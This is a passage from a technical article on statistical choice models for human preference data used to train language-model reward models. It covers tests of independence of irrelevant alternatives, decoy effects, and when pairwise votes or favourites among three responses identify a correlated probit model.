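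That warning applies even more to reward models. A developer could fit the last-layer weights to annotators' favourites among three responses, then delete the paraphrases and refit. A large change in the weights might mean that the utilities are correlated, or only that the network's features leave out something people care about. With free scores and a single menu, the test can't detect anything, because deleting an option from the analysis doesn't change the ratio of the other options' shares. The paraphrase probe avoids both problems by removing the option from the menu annotators see.

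The test's record is also mixed. In a three-option example with one variable and 1,000 choices, Hausman and McFadden calculated that a test meant to reject a true logit model 5% of the time would do so 5.006% of the time. Later simulations with more realistic data were less favourable. Cheng and Long found in 2007 that tests of this family often reject data generated by a logit model, even in very large samples, and often accept data generated by other models, as Seshadri and Ugander recount. Fry and Harris, in *Testing for Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, found that the result on the same data can depend on which test and which variant the analyst uses.

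Another approach is to fit a larger model that includes the logit as a special case and check whether it fits significantly better. The test's reliability depends on the larger model chosen. In the simulations of *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019), a test against a model in which the other options on the menu affect each option's appeal falsely rejected IIA at the intended rate of 5%. A test against a fully unrestricted model rejected IIA far too often, and needed a lot of data to become reliable even with six options.

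### How much data a general test needs

The paraphrase probe looks for one particular violation, while Seshadri and Ugander ask how much data a test would need to detect any violation. Their test receives $N$ choices from a fixed collection of menus and must decide whether the choice distribution satisfies IIA on those menus or is at least $\delta$ away in total variation from every distribution that does. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They measure a test by the worst-case average of its false rejection rate and its missed violation rate, which is one half for a coin flip.

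In the worst case, a test provably does little better than a coin flip until $N$ reaches a certain size. That size depends on how the menus overlap and on $d$, the sum of the menu sizes. The results for $n$ options, omitting constant factors, are as follows.

| Menus in the test | $d$ | Choices needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible menu | $n2^{n-1}$ | $\sqrt{n}\,2^{n/2} / \big((\log n)^{5/2}\,\delta^2\big)$ |
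| Every pair | $n(n-1)$ | $n/\delta^2$ |
| Pairs that form a single loop | $2n$ | does not grow with $n$ |

When the number of options rises from 10 to 50, the requirement grows fivefold for pairs. For all menus, $\sqrt{d}$ grows from 72 to about 168 million, and the logarithm in the formula offsets only a small part of that growth.

The proof starts from options that people choose equally often, then alternately raises and lowers the choice probabilities around each loop. This leaves every option's total wins unchanged, so the logit fit stays the same. Each loop can go in either direction, so each added loop doubles the number of possible violations. Researchers who don't know which violation to expect have to test for all of them, and each one has only a small effect on the data.

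For this reason, when there are many options, failing to reject IIA is only weak evidence that it holds. If a dataset has far fewer choices than the bound requires, a general test would usually miss even a clear violation in the population. A test also provides no evidence about menus that annotators never saw. Both limits matter for a reward model, because its options are all the texts a language model might write.

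The bounds apply to the best possible test on the violations that are hardest to detect, so a probe with 150 answers can still find a large violation where theory predicts one. But small violations take many answers to detect, even on small menus. Luce considered comparing the ratio of two options' shares with and without a third option, and concluded that this would take thousands of observations. If three options are about equally popular, detecting a 20% change in the ratio takes roughly 2,400 answers per menu. Seshadri and Ugander suggest that researchers with little data put all of it into one loop of comparisons, where a rejection would be more trustworthy than one from votes spread thinly over every pair.

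### Violations in real choices

In *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives*, Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016) tested IIA on existing datasets and found that it held in some cases and failed in others. The data included clicks on types of Japanese restaurant in search results, the genre of music people played next and choices of transport. The researchers also wrote an algorithm that sorts options into groups of close substitutes, and the grouped model predicted choices better than the logit model did.

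Records of ordinary behaviour are harder to interpret than experimental data. People who see different restaurants in their search results may have searched for different things, so the ratio of choices between two restaurants can change between menus because different people saw them. Randomly assigning people to menus removes this problem.

Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, included a control survey, though they asked about similarity instead of preference. Participants saw a picture of food and chose the most similar of three or four others. In one survey, 207 people answered questions designed to violate IIA. In the control, the researchers drew the options at random from the same 100 pictures. A chi-square test rejected IIA in both, with p-values of 0.000015 and 0.00002. The researchers also estimated how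 much an option's score shifted from one menu to another. In both surveys, the typical shift was about 14% of the spread in scores between options, so the violations were not confined to questions designed to produce them.

In the clearest case, kiwi did better when the third option was a strawberry, and raspberry did better when the third option was a pear. Corrêa and colleagues attribute this to a context effect, in which a second red fruit changes which features people attend to. Correlated utilities would also produce this pattern, since a strawberry would take more votes from raspberry than from kiwi.

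To rule out differences between people, they calculated how improbable each participant's answers were, given everyone's answers, and compared the most and least typical participants. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but not after they removed one outlier (p = 0.27). This is weak evidence that participants had the same preferences, because two equally large groups with opposite preferences would also pass the check. Each person's answers would still be about equally improbable.

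### Decoys and other context effects

Correlation can't fully explain a dataset in which adding an option raises another option's share, because no random utility model allows that. Someone who picks A from A, B and C values A most of the three, so they would also pick A from A and B alone. If A's share rises when C is added, C must have changed how people judge A or B.

Marketing researchers have reported such rises with decoys, options that are clearly worse than one alternative but not clearly worse than the other. A decoy for response A might be a copy of A with an obvious factual error. The table shows how the vote might change if A and B start out even and a developer adds a response similar to A.

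| | A | B | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA holds | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Correlated utilities | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Decoy effect | 57% | 38% | 5% |

Only the last row contradicts every random utility model, because A's share rises above its original 50%. A change in the ratio of A to B isn't enough to do that. Detecting a rise from 50% to 57% takes about 800 answers per menu, many more than detecting a close substitute.

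Votes on pairs can also rule out every random utility model, but only in extreme cases. Any ranking of A, B and C agrees with one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so under any random utility model the three vote shares must add up to between 1 and 2. The shares in the earlier cycle among X, Y and Z add up to 1.83, which differences in taste can explain. If each response had beaten the next with 70% of the vote, the shares would have added up to 2.1, too high for any random utility model.

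There is much less evidence about decoys among written responses than among consumer goods. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) gives language models a choice between two options, adds an irrelevant third and measures whether the choice shifts. It also tests whether assigning the model a personality reduces the effect. But the models choose between described options, so the results don't establish how a model or a person would compare two answers to a prompt.

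Until there is direct evidence, developers who ask annotators to pick a favourite from three responses can include some decoys and check whether adding a decoy increases another response's votes. They need one group of annotators to judge the pairs and another to judge the triples. Full rankings won't reveal a decoy effect, because an annotator who ranks A above B has already seen the decoy, and their first choice among the three always ranks above the other two.

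## Why unlinked pairwise comparisons cannot reveal correlation

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that votes on pairs don't determine the covariance matrix of a correlated probit model, even with unlimited votes on every pair. Many covariance matrices, each combined with suitable means, predict exactly the same votes. So a developer who finds that a dataset violates the Bradley-Terry model can't identify the covariance matrix by fitting a correlated probit model to the same votes.

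The result concerns unlinked comparisons, which show what share of people prefer each response in a pair but not which answers came from the same person. Most reward-model training uses only this information. Even full rankings become unlinked if the developer splits them into pairs and sums a separate loss for each pair, because the total loss then depends only on how often each response beat each of the others.

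### The theorem and its easy case

The claim would be trivial without the normalization introduced earlier, which subtracts each person's average utility over the options and fixes the total variance. For $n$ options with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it requires

$$\sum_i \mu_i = 0, \qquad \sum_j \Sigma_{ij} = 0 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i \Sigma_{ii} = n .$$

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also assume that $\Sigma$ has rank $n-1$, so utilities vary in every direction that remains after the subtraction. This rules out perfect duplicates.

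By the theorem, for three or more options and any normalized $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, infinitely many other normalized models give the same $P(U_i > U_j)$ for every pair. This problem does not arise with two options, because a single vote share determines the one remaining parameter.

When all the means are equal, as in Debreu's bus example, the difference $U_i - U_j$ is normal with mean zero, so it is positive half the time whatever its variance. Every pair therefore splits evenly under every covariance matrix, and the votes contain no information about correlation.

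### Changing means and spreads together

When the means differ, the vote share for a pair depends on the ratio $(\mu_i - \mu_j)/\sigma_{ij}$, where $\sigma_{ij}$ is the spread, or standard deviation, of $U_i - U_j$. The votes fix each ratio but neither its numerator nor its denominator. We can therefore move the means slightly, to $\tilde\mu$, and adjust every spread to match:

$$\tilde\sigma_{ij} = \sigma_{ij}\, \frac{\tilde\mu_i - \tilde\mu_j}{\mu_i - \mu_j} .$$

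All the vote shares stay the same. The new spreads must still come from a covariance matrix, which limits the values they can take. For example, $U_1 - U_3$ is the sum of $U_1 - U_2$ and $U_2 - U_3$, so its standard deviation can't exceed the sum of theirs. The rank assumption leaves some slack in all such conditions, so any small enough change is valid. With three or more options, infinitely many small changes to the means do more than change the unit of utility, and each gives a different model.

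The argument is simpler when two options have equal means. Each is then chosen over the other half the time, whatever the spread $\sigma_{ij}$ is, so we can change $\sigma_{ij}$ slightly and keep all the other spreads fixed without changing any pairwise choice probability.

The table shows this freedom for response A, its near-duplicate A′ and the independent response B. Their mean utilities in the original example are 0, 0.3 and 0.5. The table keeps the means of A and A′ fixed and varies B's mean. In every row, 83% of people prefer A′ to A, 64% prefer B to A and 56% prefer B to A′.

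| Mean of B | Spread of B − A | Spread of B − A′ | Correlation of A′ − A with B − A | Favourite of three: A, A′, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 0.74 | 14%, 31%, 55% |
| 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.11 | 7%, 38%, 55% |
| 0.55 | 1.56 | 1.77 | −0.61 | 1%, 43%, 55% |

The fourth column shows whether people who especially like the tidying in A′ also tend to prefer B to A. In the first row they do, and in the last row they tend to prefer A. We can't determine even the direction of this relationship from votes on pairs, although it affects how many people would choose A when offered all three options.

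### How much the votes leave open

After normalization, the model has $n-1$ free means. A symmetric matrix whose rows sum to zero is determined by its off-diagonal entries, which number $n(n-1)/2$, and fixing the unit removes one. The total is

$$(n-1) + \frac{n(n-1)}{2} - 1 = \frac{(n-1)(n+2)}{2} - 1 .$$

There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise vote shares, which is $n-2$ fewer than the number of unknowns. The shortfall comes from the $n-1$ gaps between the means, minus one because the unit of utility is arbitrary. If the means are all equal, the votes show only that they are equal, and the whole covariance matrix is undetermined apart from its scale.

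| Options | Parameters | Vote shares | Undetermined if all means differ | Undetermined if all means are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 53 | 45 | 8 | 44 |
| 100 | 5,048 | 4,950 | 98 | 4,949 |

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues call pairwise data "fundamentally insufficient" for learning correlation, which is correct if learning means recovering the whole matrix. But pairs do contain some information about correlation unless the means are equal.

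In the example with A, A′ and B, the conditions on the spreads restrict B's mean to between about 0.43 and 0.57. In every model in that range, the spread of A′ − A is less than 36% of either of the other two spreads. The votes therefore show that people disagree much less about A′ versus A than about B versus either. Under the probit model, the votes also give the order of the mean utilities, since a majority prefers $i$ to $j$ exactly when $\mu_i > \mu_j$. If the developer also knew the relative sizes of the gaps between means, perhaps from numerical ratings, and no two means were equal, the pairwise votes would determine the entire covariance matrix.

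All of this assumes that utilities are normally distributed, and it works poorly when the vote is close. If 520 of 1,000 annotators prefer one response, the estimated ratio $(\mu_i - \mu_j)/\sigma_{ij}$ is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.04. Because zero is within two standard errors of this estimate, the votes would put no upper limit on the spread $\sigma_{ij}$ even if the developer knew the gap in means exactly.

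Simulations by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fit this more qualified reading. They drew users from known probit models, gave each fitted model a user's ranking of four options and used it to predict the user's preference between two others. With equal means and random covariances, a probit model fitted to pairs had a median accuracy of 51%, no better than guessing, while one fitted to users' favourites among three options reached 67%. When the means were also random, the two probit models reached 68% and 71% and the logit model only 63%, so the pairs did provide some useful information about correlation.

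But fitting a full covariance matrix to pairs can also make a model less accurate. When the simulated utilities were independent with equal variances and random means, the probit model fitted to pairs learned correlations that didn't exist and was less accurate than the logit model (66% against 70%). In the correlated case, the matrix it learned could depend on the starting values of the fit, so a developer shouldn't interpret such a matrix just because the software returned one.

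### When responses share features

The theorem gives every option its own means and covariances. A reward model that computes utilities from text has fewer unknowns. Suppose each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and the weights vary across people with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$. If two responses differ in their features by $\delta$, the share preferring the first is

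$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m^\top \delta}{\sqrt{\delta^\top S\, \delta}}\right) .$$

Suppose the features are detail and formality. People give detail an average weight of 1 and formality an average weight of 0, and both weights have variance 1. If the weights are uncorrelated, a response that is one unit more detailed wins 76% of the time, whether it is one unit more formal or one unit less formal. If the weights have a correlation of 0.5, it wins 72% of the time when it is more formal and 84% when it is less formal. The positive correlation makes people disagree more about a response that is both more detailed and more formal, which moves its win rate closer to 50%.

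Here unlinked pairs do reveal correlation. In general, if $m$ isn't zero, $S$ has full rank and the comparisons cover enough combinations of features, the vote shares determine $m$ and $S$ up to a common unit. Two such formulas can agree for every $\delta$ only if their numerators are proportional and so are their denominators. This is consistent with the theorem, which excludes cases where the covariance matrix of the responses has a rank below $n-1$, as it does when there are many more responses than features.

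This is a fragile way to learn about correlation, though, because the developer would have to be confident that utilities are weighted sums of the chosen features. If the average person dislikes answers that are both detailed and formal, the votes could also be 72% and 84% with no correlation between the weights.

### Two answers from one person

A safer remedy is to record which annotator made each comparison. Suppose each annotator has stable tastes and compares response 1 with response 2, then with response 3. An annotator chooses response 1 both times exactly when $U_1$ is higher than both $U_2$ and $U_3$, so the share who do this is the share who would name response 1 as their favourite of the three.

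If other annotators do the same with response 2 or response 3 as the shared response, the developer gets all three best-of-three shares without showing a menu of three. The same answers also give the vote share for each pair. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the best-of-three and pairwise shares for every set of three options together determine the normalized means and covariances.

In the bus example, suppose commuters compare the blue bus with each red bus. If the two answers come from different people, both are blue 25% of the time whatever the correlation. If they come from the same person, both are blue 33% of the time when the utilities are independent and 50% when the red buses are interchangeable. Linking votes by annotator can also separate the three models of A, A′ and B, which no number of unlinked votes could do. Of 100 annotators who compared A with both rivals, about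 14, 7 or 1 would choose A twice, depending on the model.

Knowing that the same annotator made two comparisons helps reveal correlation only if the comparisons share a response, or if a reward model connects different prompts through features of the text. The annotator's tastes must also last from one question to the next. If people drew new utilities for every question, as Thurstone's single observer does, linked answers would be no more informative than unlinked ones. A choice among three responses would still reveal correlation, because the person weighs all three at the same time.

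### Fresh noise and repeated questions

Real annotators fall between these extremes. Their tastes are fairly stable, but they misread, hurry or hesitate. A common model adds noise $e$ to each judgement, so that a person prefers $i$ to $j$ when $U_i - U_j + e$ is positive. The noise is normal with variance $\omega^2$ and independent across answers.

Let the bus utilities again have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of $\rho$ between the red buses and none with the blue one. The two noisy differences that decide a commuter's answers then have a correlation of $(1+\rho)/(2+\omega^2)$, and the share choosing blue both times is

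$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{2\pi} \arcsin\!\left(\frac{1+\rho}{2+\omega^2}\right) .$$

Noise makes the answers look less correlated than the underlying tastes are. The second and third rows of the table below show the same share of commuters choosing blue twice, although one row is for independent tastes and the other is for interchangeable red buses judged with a lot of noise.

| Correlation of red buses | Noise variance | Blue chosen both times | Same answer when a pair is repeated | Cycles across the three pairs |
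|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 67% | 17% |
| 0 | 2 | 29% | 67% | 13% |

The developer can distinguish the two cases by repeating a question. If the same commuter compares blue with the first red bus again, only noise can change the answer. The developer can use the rate of agreement to estimate the correlation between repeated judgements, $2/(2+\omega^2)$. Dividing the correlation between the two different judgements by this number cancels the noise and leaves $(1+\rho)/2$. The result is 0.5 in the second row, so $\rho = 0$, and 1 in the third row, so $\rho = 1$.

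Agreement between different annotators, which developers usually report, can't replace this check because agreement falls both when people make mistakes and when their tastes differ.

Annotators who are asked the same question twice may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make the noise look too small and lead the developer to underestimate the correlation between the red buses. Separating the two questions and reversing the order of the responses should help. The last column of the table can be used to check for noise without repeating questions. Someone who judges without noise never produces a cycle, so cycles within one person's answers are a sign of noise.

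### What psychologists had already established

Psychologists had already studied the correlated probit model under Thurstone's name, mostly with full rankings or with a design called multiple judgment, in which each respondent compares every pair. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' claim that, before their work, no results existed on whether choices identify the model is therefore too broad.

Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, grouped covariance matrices into classes that ranking data cannot tell apart. Tsai (2003), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment*, did the same for linked pairs. As Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt, in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, restate the rule, a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is equivalent to any valid matrix of the form

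$$\tilde\Sigma = c\,\Sigma + d\,\mathbf{1}^\top + \mathbf{1}\,d^\top ,$$

where $c$ is a positive number, $d$ is any list of $n$ numbers and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The noise variances are multiplied by $c$ too. The number $c$ changes the unit, and $d$ reflects shifts that affect all of a person's utilities equally. These are the same ambiguities that the normalization in the newer theorem removes.

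The parameter counts agree as well. *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone's Unrestricted Model* (Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández, 2007) starts with $n$ means and $n(n+1)/2$ variances and covariances and imposes $n+2$ constraints, which leaves $(n-1)(n+2)/2 - 1$ parameters.

The psychologists Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt fitted the model to choices by 294 Spanish students, who each said which car they would rather buy in all 21 pairs of seven compact cars. If the answers were not linked by student, they would give only 21 vote shares, too few to estimate 26 parameters. Linking them adds 210 correlations, one for each pair of questions, which is more than enough to estimate the parameters and the noise. A model with independent utilities fitted badly, even with a different variance for each car (test statistic 431 on 218 degrees of freedom). The model with a full covariance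 matrix fitted well (182 on 204 degrees of freedom).

The data behind such a matrix determine which pairs are more closely related than others, but not the sign of any individual correlation. In a smaller study, Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández used answers from 96 female college students, who compared six famous women in all 15 pairs and chose the one they would rather talk to for an hour. With every variance set to 1, the estimated correlation between preferences for Barbara Bush and Nancy Reagan was 0.74, and between Reagan and Hillary Clinton it was −0.37. An equivalent solution with $c = 1.10$ changed these to 0.71 and −0.51, and with $c = 0.5$ the second correlation would be about 0.32.

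For the same reason, a model with independent utilities can fit well even if tastes are correlated. The covariance matrix of A, A′ and B is equivalent to one with independent utilities and variances of 0.05, 0.05 and 1.95. Neither rankings nor choices from any menu can distinguish the two matrices, because both imply the same behaviour, with people differing little over A versus A′ and a great deal over B.

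Part of the newer paper's claim still holds. The psychologists' results required each respondent to rank all the options or compare every pair. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues need only votes on pairs and choices of a favourite from three options, and every answer can come from a different person. This matters for language models because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of options. Each person would have to make 21 comparisons for seven cars, but 4,950 for 100 responses.

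## Recovering correlation from choices among three

Suppose three responses all have mean utility 0 and variance 1. The utilities of responses 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.9, and response 1 is independent of both. Annotators split 50–50 on every pair, so a developer can't infer the correlation from votes on pairs. But when annotators choose among all three, about 45% pick response 1 and 27.5% pick each of the others, as in the bus example. The developer can calculate the correlation from these shares.

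### From a share to a correlation

An annotator picks response 1 when $U_1 - U_2$ and $U_1 - U_3$ are both positive. As with the buses, each difference has variance 2 and the correlation between them is $r = (1+0.9)/2 = 0.95$. We can write them as

$$U_1 - U_2 = \sqrt{2}\,Z, \qquad U_1 - U_3 = \sqrt{2}\,\big(rZ + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,W\big),$$

where $Z$ and $W$ are independent standard normal variables. Now plot each annotator as the point $(Z, W)$. The points are equally dense in every direction from the origin, so a wedge with its tip at the origin contains a share of annotators equal to its angle divided by 360°.

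Each difference is positive on one side of a line through the origin, and the angle between the two lines is $\arccos r$. The two positive sides overlap in a wedge of $180° - \arccos r$, which equals $90° + \arcsin r$. Dividing by a full turn, in radians, gives

$$P(1) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi} .$$

With $r = 0.95$, the wedge is 161.8° wide and contains 44.9% of annotators. Solving for $r$ gives $r = -\cos(2\pi P(1))$, so a developer who observes $P(1) = 0.449$ recovers $r = 0.95$. Since $r = (1+\rho)/2$, the correlation $\rho$ between responses 2 and 3 is $2r - 1 = 0.9$.

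The last step relied on knowing that response 1 is independent of the others and that all variances are equal. A developer wouldn't know this, but with equal means the three shares still determine everything that choices can reveal. Draw the responses as the corners of a triangle in which the length of each side is the spread of the difference between two utilities. By the law of cosines, the cosine of the angle $A_i$ at corner $i$ is the correlation between the two differences that involve response $i$. The formula then becomes

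$$P(i) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{A_i}{360°} .$$

Here the shares give angles of about 18°, 81° and 81°. By the law of sines, the side between responses 2 and 3 is 0.32 times as long as each of the others. People therefore disagree roughly a third as much over 2 versus 3 as they do over either of them versus 1.

### Three responses with different means

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the same kind of data determines a correlated probit model of three options when the means differ too. Their proof uses the same geometry, except that the cloud of annotators is no longer centred where the lines meet.

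Once each person's three utilities sum to zero, any two determine the third, so each person is a point on a plane. Along each of three lines, a different pair of utilities is equal. The lines meet where all three utilities are equal and cut the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The share of people in a slice is the share who give that ranking.

The utilities are normal, so people form a cloud that is densest at the mean and usually elliptical. The proof stretches the plane until the cloud is round, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Stretching keeps the lines straight and leaves everyone in the same slice, but it changes the angles between the lines. The new angles contain all the information about covariance.

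Votes on pairs give the distance from the centre of the cloud to each line where two responses tie. If a share $p$ of people prefer one response to the other, that distance is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations. In the running example of A, its near-duplicate A′ and the independent response B, 83% prefer A′ to A, 64% prefer B to A and 56% prefer B to A′, so the distances are 0.95, 0.35 and 0.14.

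Choices among all three options determine the angles. When the distances of two lines are fixed, the share of people in the wedge between them rises strictly as the wedge widens, so only one angle fits the observed share. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove this for the wedge of people who disagree with the majority on both pairs. It also holds for the other wedges, because the rate at which the share grows with the correlation is a normal density, which is always positive. In the example, 7% pick A, 38% pick A′ and 55% pick B, which corresponds to a triangle with angles of 84° at A, 84° at A′ and 13° at B.

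The law of sines again gives the spreads. If the spread of B − A is 1, the spread of B − A′ is also 1 and that of A′ − A is 0.224. Multiplying each spread by the distance of its line gives the gap between the two means. The gaps are 0.21 between A and A′, 0.14 between A′ and B, and 0.35 between A and B, which are proportional to the true gaps of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

The covariance matrix follows from the spreads. Let $s_{ij}$ be the squared spread of $U_i - U_j$, with $s_{ii} = 0$. Let $\bar s_i$ be the average of $s_{ij}$ over all $j$, and $\bar s$ the average over all $i$ and $j$. Then

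$$\Sigma_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(s_{ij} - \bar s_i - \bar s_j + \bar s\big),$$

and a final rescaling gives the matrix the required total variance. In the example, the normalized matrix gives A and A′ a correlation of 0.80 and gives each of them a correlation of −0.95 with B. The utilities that generated the example had correlations of 0.95 and 0. Both matrices predict the same choices, so a developer should interpret the recovered spreads, not the individual correlations.

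In the previous section, three models of A, A′ and B gave the same predictions for every pair but predicted that 14%, 7% or 1% of people would pick A from all three. The observed share is 7%, which rules out the other two models.

### Putting overlapping triples on one scale

A dataset with more than three responses contains multiple triples, and the argument so far determines the means and spreads within each triple only up to a unit of utility. Triples that share a pair can be converted to the same unit, because the pair's spread must be the same in both.

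Suppose annotators also judge A, A′ and a fourth response C, and the spread of A′ − A is 0.158 times that of C − A. In the triple with B, it was 0.224 times that of B − A, so the spread of C − A is 0.224/0.158, or 1.42, times that of B − A. Choices among A, B and C then give the remaining spread, that of C − B.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues extend this to any number of options. They take the unit from the triple of options 1, 2 and 3, and convert every triple (1, 2, $k$) to that unit using the shared pair 1 and 2. They can then convert every triple (1, $j$, $k$), because it shares the pair 1 and $j$ with (1, 2, $j$). Every remaining triple shares a pair with a triple containing option 1, so they can convert it too. This gives the spread of every pair and the gap between every two means. The formula for $\Sigma_{ij}$ works for any number of options, and the gaps determine the means because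 the means must sum to zero.

The triples that contain option 1 include every pair, so they are enough to identify the model. If no two means are equal and a developer has votes on every pair, the $n-2$ triples (1, 2, $k$) are enough for $n$ responses. These triples give all the gaps between means in one unit, and each remaining spread is then the gap divided by $\Phi^{-1}$ of the vote share. The number of triples equals the number of unknowns that votes on pairs leave undetermined in this case. This method is unreliable for evenly matched responses because it divides a small gap by a number close to zero.

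### What annotators have to be asked

The paper calls its data "best-of-three", but the proof uses more than the favourites from each triple. It starts from the identity

$$P(U_i \ge U_j \ge U_k) = P(U_j \ge U_k) - P(U_j \ge U_i, U_k) .$$

People who prefer $j$ to $k$ either like $j$ best or rank $i$ above $j$. Subtracting those whose favourite is $j$ leaves the people who rank the three in the order $i$, $j$, $k$. In the example, 83% prefer A′ to A and 38% pick A′ from all three, so 45% must rank B first, A′ second and A last. The same subtraction gives the share of people who hold each of the other rankings.

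| Ranking | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| A, A′, B | 6% |
| A, B, A′ | 1% |
| A′, A, B | 29% |
| A′, B, A | 9% |
| B, A, A′ | 10% |
| B, A′, A | 45% |

Votes on pairs and favourites among three therefore provide the same information together as full rankings of three, though neither does alone. A normalized probit model of three options has four unknowns, and the kinds of data compare as follows.

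| Data on one triple | Independent numbers | Enough for the four unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on the three pairs | 3 | No |
| Favourites among the three | 2 | No |
| Votes on pairs and favourites | 5 | Yes |
| Full rankings | 5 | Yes |

A developer who sees only favourites can't tell whether a response is popular because it is better or because it differs from the others. The shares of 45%, 27.5% and 27.5% came from three equally good responses, two of them highly correlated. Three independent utilities of variance 1 produce the same shares if response 1 has a mean of 0.39 and the others have a mean of 0. The developer needs votes on pairs to distinguish the two explanations, because response 1 wins 50% of its comparisons in the first case and 61% in the second.

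With more than three responses, the triples overlap, and favourites alone provide more numbers. Four responses have 8 unknowns, and the favourites from their four triples give 8 numbers. Five responses have 13 unknowns, and their ten triples give 20 numbers. Favourites from every triple might be enough, but having at least as many numbers as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, and the theorem doesn't cover this case.

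The simplest way to collect the required data is to have each annotator pick a favourite from three responses and then say which of the other two is better. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also assume full rankings of three when estimating from limited data. Developers who collect longer rankings already have this data, as long as they don't split the rankings into pairs. A ranking of four responses contains rankings of four triples, and a ranking of nine contains 84.

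The developer can also combine pairwise choices from some annotators with favourites from others, but only if both groups come from the same population and people's utilities don't change between menus. The decoy effect violates the second condition. In the earlier example, A and B tied as a pair, and A's share rose to 57% when the developer added a flawed copy of A. The identity then gives 50% − 57%, or −7%, as the share who rank the copy first, A second and B last. If a share is negative by more than sampling error can explain, no random utility model fits, and the developer should not go on to estimate the covariance matrix.

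Random errors are harder to notice. Suppose that each time annotators see a response, they misjudge it by an independent normal error of variance 0.2. In the opening example, response 1's share would fall from 45% to 42%, and the same calculation would give a correlation of 0.75 instead of 0.9. The model would still predict other annotators' choices correctly, because they make similar errors, but it would understate how well someone's liking for response 2 predicts their liking for response 3. Repeating questions to the same annotator, as described earlier, can separate error from taste.

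### How much depends on normal utilities

Full rankings of three responses provide five numbers for four unknowns, which leaves one number to check the model. The gaps between means must add up, as they do in the example (0.21 + 0.14 = 0.35). The earlier population, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, fails this check because in a probit model the majority always prefers the response with the higher mean, so majorities can't form a cycle.

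The theorem identifies the covariance matrix if utilities are assumed to be normally distributed, but other distributions may predict the same choices. Without assuming any distribution, a developer can't recover utilities, because only their order affects choices. The developer could at most learn how common each ranking is in the population. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, attributes to Block and Marschak the result that choices from every menu determine these frequencies for up to three options. Barberá and Pattanaik (1986) and Fishburn (1998) showed that they generally don't for four or more.

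Fishburn's counterexample has four options, which here can be a formal and a casual version of a good answer and of a poor one. Everyone ranks both good answers above both poor ones. The two populations in the example differ only in how a person's style preference between the good answers is related to their style preference between the poor ones.

| Population | Half of the people rank | The other half rank |
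|---|---|---|
| Matching tastes | Good formal, good casual, poor formal, poor casual | Good casual, good formal, poor casual, poor formal |
| Crossed tastes | Good formal, good casual, poor casual, poor formal | Good casual, good formal, poor formal, poor casual |

In the population with matching tastes, people who prefer the formal version of the good answer also prefer the formal version of the poor one. In the population with crossed tastes, people who prefer the formal version of the good answer prefer the casual version of the poor one. Both populations produce the same vote shares on every menu. If both good answers are available, each gets half the votes. If only one is available, everyone picks it. If neither is available, the votes split evenly between the poor answers.

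Full rankings of three don't help either. Any three of these answers include both good ones or both poor ones, but not both pairs, so no annotator reveals both tastes at once. For instance, when annotators rank the two good answers and the poor formal one, half of each population puts the good formal answer first, the good casual one second and the poor formal one last, and the other half swaps the good answers. Unless the developer assumes a distribution, the data that identify a probit model therefore can't distinguish matching tastes from crossed tastes, which is a correlation the developer would want to learn.

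Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, compare this to knowing two marginal distributions but not their joint distribution. Choices show how many people prefer formality in good answers and how many prefer it in poor ones, but not whether they are the same people. Exchanging the bottom halves of two such rankings produces a different population that makes the same choices. They prove that any two populations with identical choices are connected by a series of such exchanges.

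The problem also arises in ordinary populations. By Turansick's theorem, a distribution of rankings is not unique if it includes two rankings that put the same group of options on top but order both that group and the remaining options differently. With at least four options, any population in which every ranking occurs meets this condition. The table compares the number of values that choices from all menus provide with the number needed to describe the distribution of rankings.

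| Options | Numbers from every menu | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 17 | 23 |
| 5 | 49 | 119 |
| 10 | 4,097 | 3,628,799 |

One way to restore uniqueness is to assume that some rankings never occur. Chambers and Turansick (2024) show that the fraction of rankings such a model can allow quickly approaches zero as the number of options grows. The probit model instead allows every ranking but restricts their probabilities. With ten options, 53 parameters determine the probabilities of all 3.6 million rankings.

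Normality settles the question of matching or crossed tastes through the spreads. For any four responses $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(U_a - U_b,\; U_c - U_d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma_{ad}^2 + \sigma_{bc}^2 - \sigma_{ac}^2 - \sigma_{bd}^2\big) .$$

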